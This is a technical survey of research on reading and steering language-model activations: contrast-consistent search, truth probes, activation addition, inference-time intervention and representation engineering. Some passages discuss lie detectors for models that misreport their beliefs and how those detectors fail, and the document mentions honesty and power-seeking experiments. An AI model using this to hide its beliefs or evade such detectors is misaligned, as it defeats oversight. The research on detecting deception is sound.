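The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range, and $p(x)$ stands for the probability that the text is true. An ordinary probe would learn $\theta$ and $b$ from labels. CCS learns them by minimising the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs. The consistency term penalises a pair whose probabilities do not add up to one:

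$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2$$

The confidence term penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2², or 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The method needs both terms because a probe could bring the consistency term to zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, or the confidence term to zero by outputting 0 for everything.

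The method answers a question by averaging $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ (0.85 in the example) and checking whether the result exceeds 0.5. But the loss does not determine whether a high score means "Yes" or "No". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50 per cent. They also sketched a way to choose between the two without labels, but did not use it in their main results.

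### How accurate it was

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model a question without worked examples and taking the answer it assigns more probability. Models often assign more probability to the same answer whatever the question. The "calibrated" version corrects for this by moving the threshold until half the answers fall on each side, which raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. A probe trained with the labels gave an upper benchmark. The tests covered ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its third column shows a simpler method that takes the leading principal component of the differences within pairs.

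| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat calibrated prompting by an average of four points across five models. The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the gain came from T5, and the average gain on the other four models was about two points. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much as that of prompting when the wording of the prompt changed.

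A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across the datasets, as good as probes trained on each dataset separately. This is better evidence for a general truth direction than the four-point gain, because a probe that had learned a quirk of the reviews should have failed on news topics.

The experiment closest to the ELK problem put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to get the model to imitate them and answer wrongly. This did not work on most of the models. With UnifiedQA, however, the accuracy of prompting fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent when it used activations from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input, but fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent when it used activations from the decoder, which produces the output. Burns and colleagues reported that correctly answered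 questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop. They did not test CCS on a deceptive model because they knew of no suitable test.

### The contrast pairs did most of the work

In the table, the principal component came within about a point of CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Emmons with a different interpretation, that much of the performance comes from the contrast pairs and standard statistics, and the new loss may matter little.

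This is close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues had done in 2016 with pairs such as "she" and "he", except that they knew which member of each pair was female, and here nobody knows which member is true. The difference between the two activations points towards truth if "Yes" is right and away from it if "No" is right. Averaging the differences therefore doesn't reveal the truth direction (after normalisation the average is exactly zero), but the differences spread out both ways along that direction, so principal component analysis can find it.

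The spread also contains versions of both CCS terms. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The terms $E[X^2]$ and $E[Y^2]$ are large when the scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term $-2E[XY]$ is large when the two members of a pair get opposite scores, which corresponds to consistency. The simple method is an old technique that already rewards consistency once someone has built the pairs, so its success doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant.

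Later variations on the loss support the same conclusion. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) tested a different loss, which gave nearly the same probe as the original at one setting and, tentatively, a more accurate one at another. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no training, and reached similar accuracy.

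Burns and colleagues had also balanced every dataset so that both answers were right equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance, and the normalisation step may be the reason. If "Yes" is nearly always right, the average "Yes" activation contains the truth component, so subtracting the average removes most of the signal the probe needs to detect. Balancing a dataset requires labels, so the method relied on some supervision.

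### A truth classifier trained on labels

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels and tested whether the result carried over to new topics. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", by filling in a template from a reliable table, and made false ones by taking the value from another row.

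Azaria and Mitchell (2023) recorded a language model's activations for each sentence and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to predict from them whether the sentence was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about, say, cities. Because the classifier is not linear, its success does not show that the model represents truth as a direction in its activations.

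Average accuracy on the unseen topic reached 71 per cent with OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent with LLaMA 2-7b, both from Meta. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few worked examples gave about 54 per cent. A classifier of the same design also got 54 per cent when it used sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that surface features of the sentences did not reveal the answers. The 71 and 83 per cent figures are for the best of five layers, which differed between the two models, so choosing a layer in advance might give lower accuracy.

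The classifier was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Azaria and Mitchell had people check 245 of them, and the classifier's accuracy was between 56 and 64 per cent, depending on the layer. It labelled about 70 per cent of these sentences true, perhaps because it labelled anything plausible as true. When they used 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a higher threshold, accuracy at the best layer rose to 71 per cent.

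Azaria and Mitchell noted that their method beat prompting by nearly 20 points, while CCS beat it by four. The comparison is loose because the models and questions were different and Azaria and Mitchell's prompting baseline was barely better than guessing. They also stated that CCS needs training data on the same topic as the test, although Burns and colleagues had reported good transfer between datasets.

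### Testing both methods on negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained few negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and got 81 to 83 per cent accuracy on the scientific facts. When they negated some of the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. Accuracy on negated statements about companies was 43 to 56 per cent. Scores below chance suggest that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

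Adding negated company sentences to the training data, along with the original facts, raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann conceded that more varied training data would probably produce better classifiers, but doubted that such data could isolate truth. Researchers can train only on sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and for those sentences "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "true and commonly believed".

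Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS, using plain sentences and their negations as pairs. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At one layer the average output was 0.99 for the plain sentences and 0.01 for the negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Normalisation should have prevented this. The figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can use differences between the two sets that remain after normalisation subtracts the averages, but they saw similar failures across the variants they tried.

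In their view the trouble goes deeper than normalisation. For any property $P$, the laws of probability give

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

If $P$ is "most people believe it", then "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency test just as truth does. So a probe might satisfy every law of probability and still track something other than truth.

Even an accurate probe would not necessarily reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices and who predicts the opposite of whatever the uncle says. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. A probe's output counts as the model's belief only if the model uses that information.

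### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss even if its outputs have nothing to do with truth. Questions can be sorted into two groups in any way, such as by whether they have an even number of letters, with $h$ equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe that gives $p(x_i^+) = h$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h$ then has zero loss. Its two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both penalties are zero.

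The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They took film reviews with a positive or negative label and added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of both texts in each pair. CCS, principal components and a clustering method all fell to 50 per cent accuracy on the reviews, and many CCS probes sorted the questions perfectly by the added word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would violate consistency, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A consistent probe has to respond to the combination of label and added word, for example by scoring "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed" as true.

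In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her opinion of each one, chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe might instead merely detect whether the label at the end matches the word in Alice's opinion.

Another experiment avoided that problem by leaving out Alice's answer. According to the prompt, Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while the others gave the correct topic. The probes differed only in their random starting values. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

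The choice of prompt also affected the results when nobody was trying to mislead the method. On TruthfulQA, an instruction to take each question literally made the probes more accurate, especially those from principal components and clustering. Such an instruction should make little difference if the methods were detecting knowledge. Without labels, nobody can tell which prompt to prefer.

Farquhar and colleagues dispute Burns's suggestion that a model would contain only a few features resembling truth, so that researchers could list them and identify the one representing the model's own beliefs. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each such set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. This is a version of the human simulator problem in which the model simulates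 many humans.

### What later work kept

Contrasting pairs stayed in use longer than the CCS loss. Even Farquhar and colleagues thought that contrasting activations might remain useful for studying models. In most later work, the researcher knows which member of a pair shows the concept, as Turner and colleagues did with "Love" and "Hate", so the pairs are in effect labeled. Zou and colleagues, who compared their own reading method with CCS in 2023, also used contrasting inputs.

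Researchers have kept trying to find what a model knows without using labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) modifies the normalisation step, on the reasoning that removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" leaves the next most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) is a more recent attempt.

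Researchers are also still trying to detect when a model misreports what it represents, though current detectors remain unreliable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of eight existing probes failed when a model played a character with false beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that detectors based on activations did much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe.

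## Steering language models by adding vectors, 2022 to 2023

While some researchers were training probes to detect truth in a language model's activations without changing its output, others were learning to change its text by adding vectors to those activations. Adding a smile vector had changed the faces from an image generator in much the same way. Two earlier experiments had already suggested that adding vectors could change text.

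### The sentiment neuron and plug-and-play models

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, that read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 units. When the researchers trained a classifier to detect sentiment from this summary, they found that a single unit accounted for nearly all of the classifier's accuracy. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together.

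Radford and colleagues then held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At 1 it wrote praise, and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, some of which included friendly sentences. They reported random samples but no success rate. Fixing one unit changes the model's activations along a direction that has a 1 in that unit's position and zeros everywhere else. Most concepts have no unit of their own, so the experiment did not provide a general method for steering.

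Two years later, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, worked out a change to the activations while the text was being written. They wanted text $x$ with some attribute $a$, such as a positive tone, and started from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

An existing language model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of the text. A small separate "attribute model", which can be a classifier or just a list of topic words, supplies $p(a \mid x)$. The method computes how to change the language model's activations to raise the attribute score, and changes them in that direction. According to *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022), this takes about ten gradient steps, and users can swap in a new attribute model, or combine several, without retraining the language model. The drawback is the extra computation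 these steps require during generation. A vector computed once and reused would avoid it.

### Steering vectors found by optimisation

The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They asked whether a frozen model already contained what it needed to produce a given sentence, if only someone could find the right push. Their model was the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. For a target sentence $x$ with $T$ tokens, they started from a random vector $z$, added it to the model's activations, and used gradient descent to adjust $z$ (never the weights) until the sentence became as probable as possible:

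$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

They then gave the model only a start marker and $\hat z$, and let it write. They scored the result with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, where 100 is a perfect match. The sentences came from film scripts, books, news and Wikipedia.

Scores depended heavily on the layer. Vectors added after the attention part of layer 6 scored 100 when added at every token and 99.8 when added only at the first. Vectors added at the embedding layer, before any processing, scored 34, and those added just before the final conversion to probabilities scored 6.7. Subramani and colleagues suspected that the embedding layer holds only low-level information and that too little computation remains after the last layer for a vector to have much effect. Later steering work has also mostly used the middle layers.

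They repeated the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences, and for 63 of the sentences all eight vectors reproduced the sentence perfectly. Vectors for the same sentence also lay close together.

Subramani and colleagues found vectors that each made a model recite one sentence, but doing arithmetic on such vectors to change a sentence's sentiment was more useful. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a strength $\lambda$ and added it to the vector for a new sentence. For "the desserts were very bland", strengths of 0.5 and 1 changed nothing, but at 1.5 the model wrote that the desserts were very tasty. When they steered from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" became a repetitive phrase about bitter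 taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. The method did about as well as systems built specifically for changing sentiment, though methods borrowed from machine translation did much better.

The method applied to a language model White's and Larsen's procedure of subtracting averages to get a direction. But it could rewrite a sentence only after a separate search had found a vector for that sentence.

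### Subtracting the cheese

Turner and his collaborators did without the search, and began with a much simpler network that had been trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a network competently pursues a goal its trainers did not intend.

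In early 2023 the team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, recorded the activations about halfway through the network, and subtracted the second set from the first. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the network ran made the mouse behave roughly as if the cheese were absent, but adding it had little effect. The team made another vector from a maze with and without an extended path to the top right of the screen. Adding this vector drew the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it had little effect. Both vectors also worked in mazes other than the ones they came from, and the team could apply them together.

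The cheese vector worked best at one particular layer, so Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked there for the network's representation of the cheese's location. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they found it in 11 of the layer's 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid over the maze, and in these 11 the values were high where the cheese was.

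To check that the channels affected the mouse's moves, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. At the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly encode the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

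Then they changed just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, setting it to 5.5 in a single channel, and the mouse often walked to the matching place in the maze. They scored how readily the network took the direct path to a chosen square and averaged the scores over all squares of small mazes. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The mouse sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

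### Activation addition

In May 2023 the same group applied the subtraction to GPT-2-XL and called the result activation addition. Turner and colleagues stressed that it needs only ordinary runs of the model, with no gradient descent. Critics later disputed how new it was. Task arithmetic, a related idea, subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights.

1. Write two prompts, one with the wanted property and one without it, and pad the shorter with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
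2. Run the model on each and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer $l$, at every token.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, token by token.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient $c$.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer $l$, add the result to the first few tokens, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

At each position $i$ that the two prompts cover, the residual stream becomes

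$$h'_i = h_i + c\,(h^+_i - h^-_i)$$

and the other positions stay as they were. The edit still reaches them through the attention parts of later layers.

One published example uses "Love" and "Hate" at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5, on the prompt "I hate you because". GPT-2-XL puts a marker at the start of every text, so "Love" becomes the marker and one token, while "Hate" becomes the marker and two tokens, "H" and "ate". The researchers pad "Love" with a space to match. The marker comes first in both sequences, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. The edit therefore adds to the activations at the next two tokens of the user's prompt, "I" and "hate". The unedited model continued by calling the other person a coward, while the edited model wrote "you're a wonderful person" and went on about wanting to be with them.

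The researchers picked this continuation as the best of three. The best-known one, in which the speaker finds the hated person beautiful and wants to be with them forever, was the best of 30. Samples chosen this way show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

The edits were also large. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, multiplied by the team's coefficient of 10, was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. When the team added random vectors of the same length instead, the output changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before and didn't turn angry. So the model is robust to a lot of noise, and the anger came from the vector's direction rather than its size.

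The "Anger" steering vector from layer 20 works mainly because of what the first 20 layers compute from the word, not because it adds an extra word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues tested this by taking the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" from the embedding table, before any layer had processed them, and adding their difference at layer 20. The completions were hardly any angrier than usual.

### What it cost, and where it failed

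To find out whether steering damages a model, Turner and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Turner et al. (2023) took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and split them into sentences. Their steering vector was the activations for "weddings" minus those for a space, added before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. They divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's, so a ratio below 1 means that steering improved the predictions. For comparison, they also put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence without changing the activations.

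| Sentences | Activation addition | Word added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Both changes improved predictions on sentences about weddings by similar amounts. On the other sentences, the extra word made predictions about 13 per cent worse, and the vector did no harm. This is good evidence that a mild edit can be selective. But it is a weak comparison with prompting, as the researchers acknowledged, because nobody who wanted text about weddings would prompt with a single stray word.

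The test also used weaker steering than many of the demonstrations. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to harm the model's predictions, and the team acknowledged that some of their demonstrations had probably done so. Wedding words appeared most often when they added the vector around layer 6, in over 90 per cent of completions compared with about 2 per cent without steering, but adding it before layer 9 made the model worse at predicting text about the shipping industry.

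The researchers also published failures. The "Love" vector without "Hate" subtracted, added at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, did not remove the insults. Subtracting even a blank space helped, perhaps by cancelling what any two prompts share. At layer 20, a wedding vector worked with a coefficient of 4 but produced broken sentences with 100, while "Anger" minus "Calm" gave readable text even with 2,000. The researchers could not explain the difference. "Anger" minus "Calm" steered the model, but "anger" minus "calm" barely did.

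Turner and colleagues searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model speak French. When they tried "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", the model explained that an "appelle" is a mare. They also tried to make it shout a set phrase after every mention of a goose, but it wrote gibberish about dying. A vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" had a more ambiguous result. Asked where people flock to see the tower, the steered model named the Vatican, then Florence, then the French Quarter of New Orleans. The vector had moved the tower out of Paris but not reliably to Rome, though Turner and colleagues included the Vatican answer in their table of successes. Activation addition seems good at changing a topic or mood, but much less good at conveying a specific fact or instruction.

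A later version of the paper added standard benchmarks on newer models. On prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112. The perplexity of its output rose from 8.9 to 13.8, so the text became less fluent. LLaMA-3's toxicity score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

Steering raised the rate at which OPT continued negative film reviews positively from 44.5 to 56.4 per cent, and LLaMA-3's rate from 41.7 to 66.9 per cent. A rival method, PREADD, did better on OPT, at 62.4 per cent, though its text was far less fluent. Turner and colleagues' claim that their results were state of the art therefore depends partly on their use of LLaMA-3, the newer model.

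People could now make a steering vector from two short prompts in a few minutes, which largely explains the method's popularity. A later method, contrastive activation addition, averages over many pairs of prompts to cancel accidental differences between the prompts in each pair.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard (2023) independently developed a similar method in *Inference-Time Intervention*, aiming to make models more truthful and using many labelled examples instead of one pair. They worked mainly with Meta's LLaMA-7B and with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

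Li and colleagues edited the outputs of individual attention heads rather than the whole residual stream. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a short vector for every token, and the layer adds these vectors to the stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all. For each head, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from its output at the last token whether the answer was true. They trained the probes on four fifths of the question-answer pairs and checked them on the rest.

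Probes on many heads did no better than guessing. The most accurate probe, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3 per cent of the time. Always answering "false" would score about 56 per cent, because there are more false answers than true ones. A second probe on the same head still beat chance when its direction was forced to be at right angles to the first, so no single direction held all the information about truth.

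The intervention uses the probes to choose heads. It ranks all heads by probe accuracy, keeps the top $K$ and leaves the others alone. For each chosen head $h$ in layer $l$ it needs a direction $\theta_l^h$ that points from false to true, and the standard deviation $\sigma_l^h$ of the head's activations along that direction, which measures how much they normally vary. While the model writes, each chosen head's output moves along its direction by $\alpha$ standard deviations:

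$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\Big(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big)$$

Here $P_l^h$ maps the stream $x_l$ into the head's smaller space, $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ brings in information from other tokens, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back. If a head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along its direction and $\alpha$ is 15, the shift is 1.5. Scaling by the standard deviation shifts each head in proportion to its usual range. The same shift applies at every token the model generates, whereas activation addition edits only the first few tokens of the prompt.

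The added term is constant, so it can be built into the model without slowing it down. Li and colleagues tested different head counts and strengths on a tenth of the questions and chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. Shifting every head worked less well, even at the best strength for that setup.

### The TruthfulQA results and the cost in helpfulness

A model can avoid every falsehood by answering "I have no comment" to every question. TruthfulQA therefore measures both the share of written answers that are true and the share that are informative, and the main result is the product of the two. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 scored the answers. A separate multiple-choice score measures how often the model ranks a true answer first. The table compares several methods on LLaMA-7B, each with access to 5 per cent of the questions. All figures are percentages.

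| Method | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Worked examples and intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

The intervention scored higher than fine-tuning on the combined metric but lower than putting worked examples in the prompt. Using the intervention along with the examples raised the score by about two points. The intervention hardly changed the multiple-choice score, which suggests that it affected how the model writes answers more than how it ranks them.

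The gains were larger in models that others had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Half of the questions were available for finding the directions, and the other half were used for testing. Alpaca's combined score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Li and colleagues' abstract reports this as the gain in truthfulness, but truthfulness alone rose from 32.7 to 66.6 per cent. Vicuna's combined score rose from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent.

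Steering lowered the share of informative answers, which is the combined score divided by the truthfulness score. The share fell from about 93 to about 84 per cent for Vicuna, and from about 97 to about 89 per cent for LLaMA-7B in the table above. For Alpaca it fell by only a point or two. Raising the strength $\alpha$ led to more answers of "I have no comment", which the benchmark's standard prompt had told the model to give unless it was certain. The combined score therefore rose with $\alpha$ at first and then fell. Li and colleagues left the choice of $\alpha$ to the user, who might want a more cautious model or a more helpful one.

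On 22 questions about superstitions, the intervention corrected 8 wrong answers and spoiled none. The model had predicted seven years of bad luck for smashing a mirror, but with the intervention it said that the pieces would break. However, the marking also accepted the answer that someone who steps on cracks in the pavement may break a leg, when the reference answer was that nothing in particular happens. Of 17 questions about the weather, the model still got 10 wrong, claiming for example that it never stops snowing in Antarctica. The intervention works best where the model has learned both a myth and its correction from its training text, and it cannot supply a fact that the model lacks.

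TruthfulQA tests only whether a model avoids common misconceptions, so a direction found on it might point away from those misconceptions and not towards truth in general. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the same directions, unchanged, to three other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. These gains are modest, but a direction that encoded only scepticism about common misconceptions would have been unlikely to help with exam questions. In all three tests the model chooses among given answers, so the results don't show whether it would write more truthful answers.

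### The best direction for reading was not the best for steering

A trained probe's weights give one possible steering direction, and the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers gives another. Li and colleagues tested both on LLaMA-7B, along with a direction from contrast-consistent search and a random one, tuning the steering strength separately for each.

| Direction | Best strength $\alpha$ | True × informative | True |
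|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 |

The difference of means gained almost 12 points, and the probe weights gained just over 4. Contrast-consistent search gained 3, even though the researchers used labels to decide which end of its direction meant "true".

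For example, suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is random noise $n$, plus 1 when the answer is true, and the second is a copy of that noise. True answers then give $(1 + n,\ n)$ and false ones give $(n,\ n)$. A classifier should use the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise and separates the two groups perfectly. The difference of means is (1, 0). Pushing along (1, 0) changes only what differs between true and false answers, while pushing along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to truth and which later layers may be using for something else.

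Li and colleagues drew a similar picture with two stretched clouds of points and concluded that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that causes truthful text. This explanation is a geometric intuition that they did not test directly. The result still shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction will steer.

### Editing the board in a game of Othello

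It is hard to say how steering a model towards "true" or "love" should change its text, but in a board game the rules determine what an edit should do. Kenneth Li, who also led the Harvard study, had worked with different colleagues on *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained a small transformer to predict the next legal move in Othello. The model saw only sequences of moves, never a board or a rule. Othello players capture discs by enclosing them, and a move is legal only if it captures something. Changing the colour of one disc can therefore change which moves are legal, and anyone can work out how from the rules.

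In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues used probes to recover the board from the same network, with labels for "my stone" and "your stone". They then added the probes' directions to the network's activations so that a disc of one player's colour would register as the other's. The network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. This showed that the network used its record of the board to choose moves, which the probes' accuracy alone could not establish.

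Steering with probe directions worked in this network but had only a weak effect in LLaMA-7B. One possible reason is that a disc's colour is an exact property with undisputed labels, whereas TruthfulQA's labels for "true" also depend on whether an answer repeats a popular myth and how cautiously it is worded.

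## The 2023 representation engineering paper: its methods and results

Li and colleagues had found that the direction that best separates true answers from false ones is a poor choice for steering a model. *Representation Engineering*, by Zou and colleagues, appeared in October 2023 and covered both reading a model's representations and steering the model. It presented a method for finding a direction, called linear artificial tomography (LAT), and several ways of using that direction to change the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues tested these methods on honesty, harmful requests, power-seeking, emotion, social bias and memorised text.

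Most of the experiments used LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's chat models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The comparisons between methods are more useful.

### Prompts for concepts and prompts for functions

The name LAT comes from brain scanning. The researcher runs texts through the model, records its activations and fits a linear model to them. Zou and colleagues distinguish concepts, such as truthfulness or risk, which the model can judge in a text, from functions, such as lying or seeking power, which the model carries out as it writes.

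To study a concept, the researcher puts each text inside a prompt that asks about that concept. For happiness, the prompt tells the model to consider the happiness in a scenario, gives the scenario, and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is". The next token would have to be the model's assessment, so the activations at that point should contain it. For TruthfulQA, the text is a question with one proposed answer, and the prompt asks about the amount of truthfulness in the answer.

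When Zou and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model scenarios without the question, the resulting direction was much less accurate. LAT is therefore partly a prompting method, because it reads the model's activations in response to a question the researcher chose.

For a function, the researcher writes two versions of the same conversation, an experimental prompt that calls for the behaviour and a reference prompt that does not. To study honesty, Zou and colleagues told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, then followed both instructions with the same true sentence from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. Any difference in the sentence's activations must therefore come from the instruction.

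The texts need no labels by default. The researcher pairs them at random when studying a concept, and can use any collection of ordinary instructions and replies when studying a function. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. Zou and colleagues consider it an advantage not to need annotators, who may be biased or may understand a concept less well than a future model does. Christiano and colleagues had raised the same concern in their example of the diamond in the vault.

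### Which token to read

A prompt produces one activation per token at each layer, so the researcher has to choose a token. With a concept prompt, the researcher can use the word for the concept, such as "happiness", or the last token before the model's answer. In a test on pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, the word "happiness" gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and the last token gave high accuracy in the middle and later layers. Zou and colleagues used the last token by default. For a function, they recorded the activations at every token of the reply, because the model has to keep up the behaviour each time it writes a token.

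The choice of which token to read mattered when a prompt contained a misleading hint. Zou and colleagues had the user suggest a random answer and then express curiosity about the model's view. On the scenarios, the hint lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.7 to 66.6 per cent when it was asked directly. Accuracy fell from 80.4 to 71.7 per cent with readings from the last token, but only from 78.6 to 76.9 per cent with readings from "happiness".

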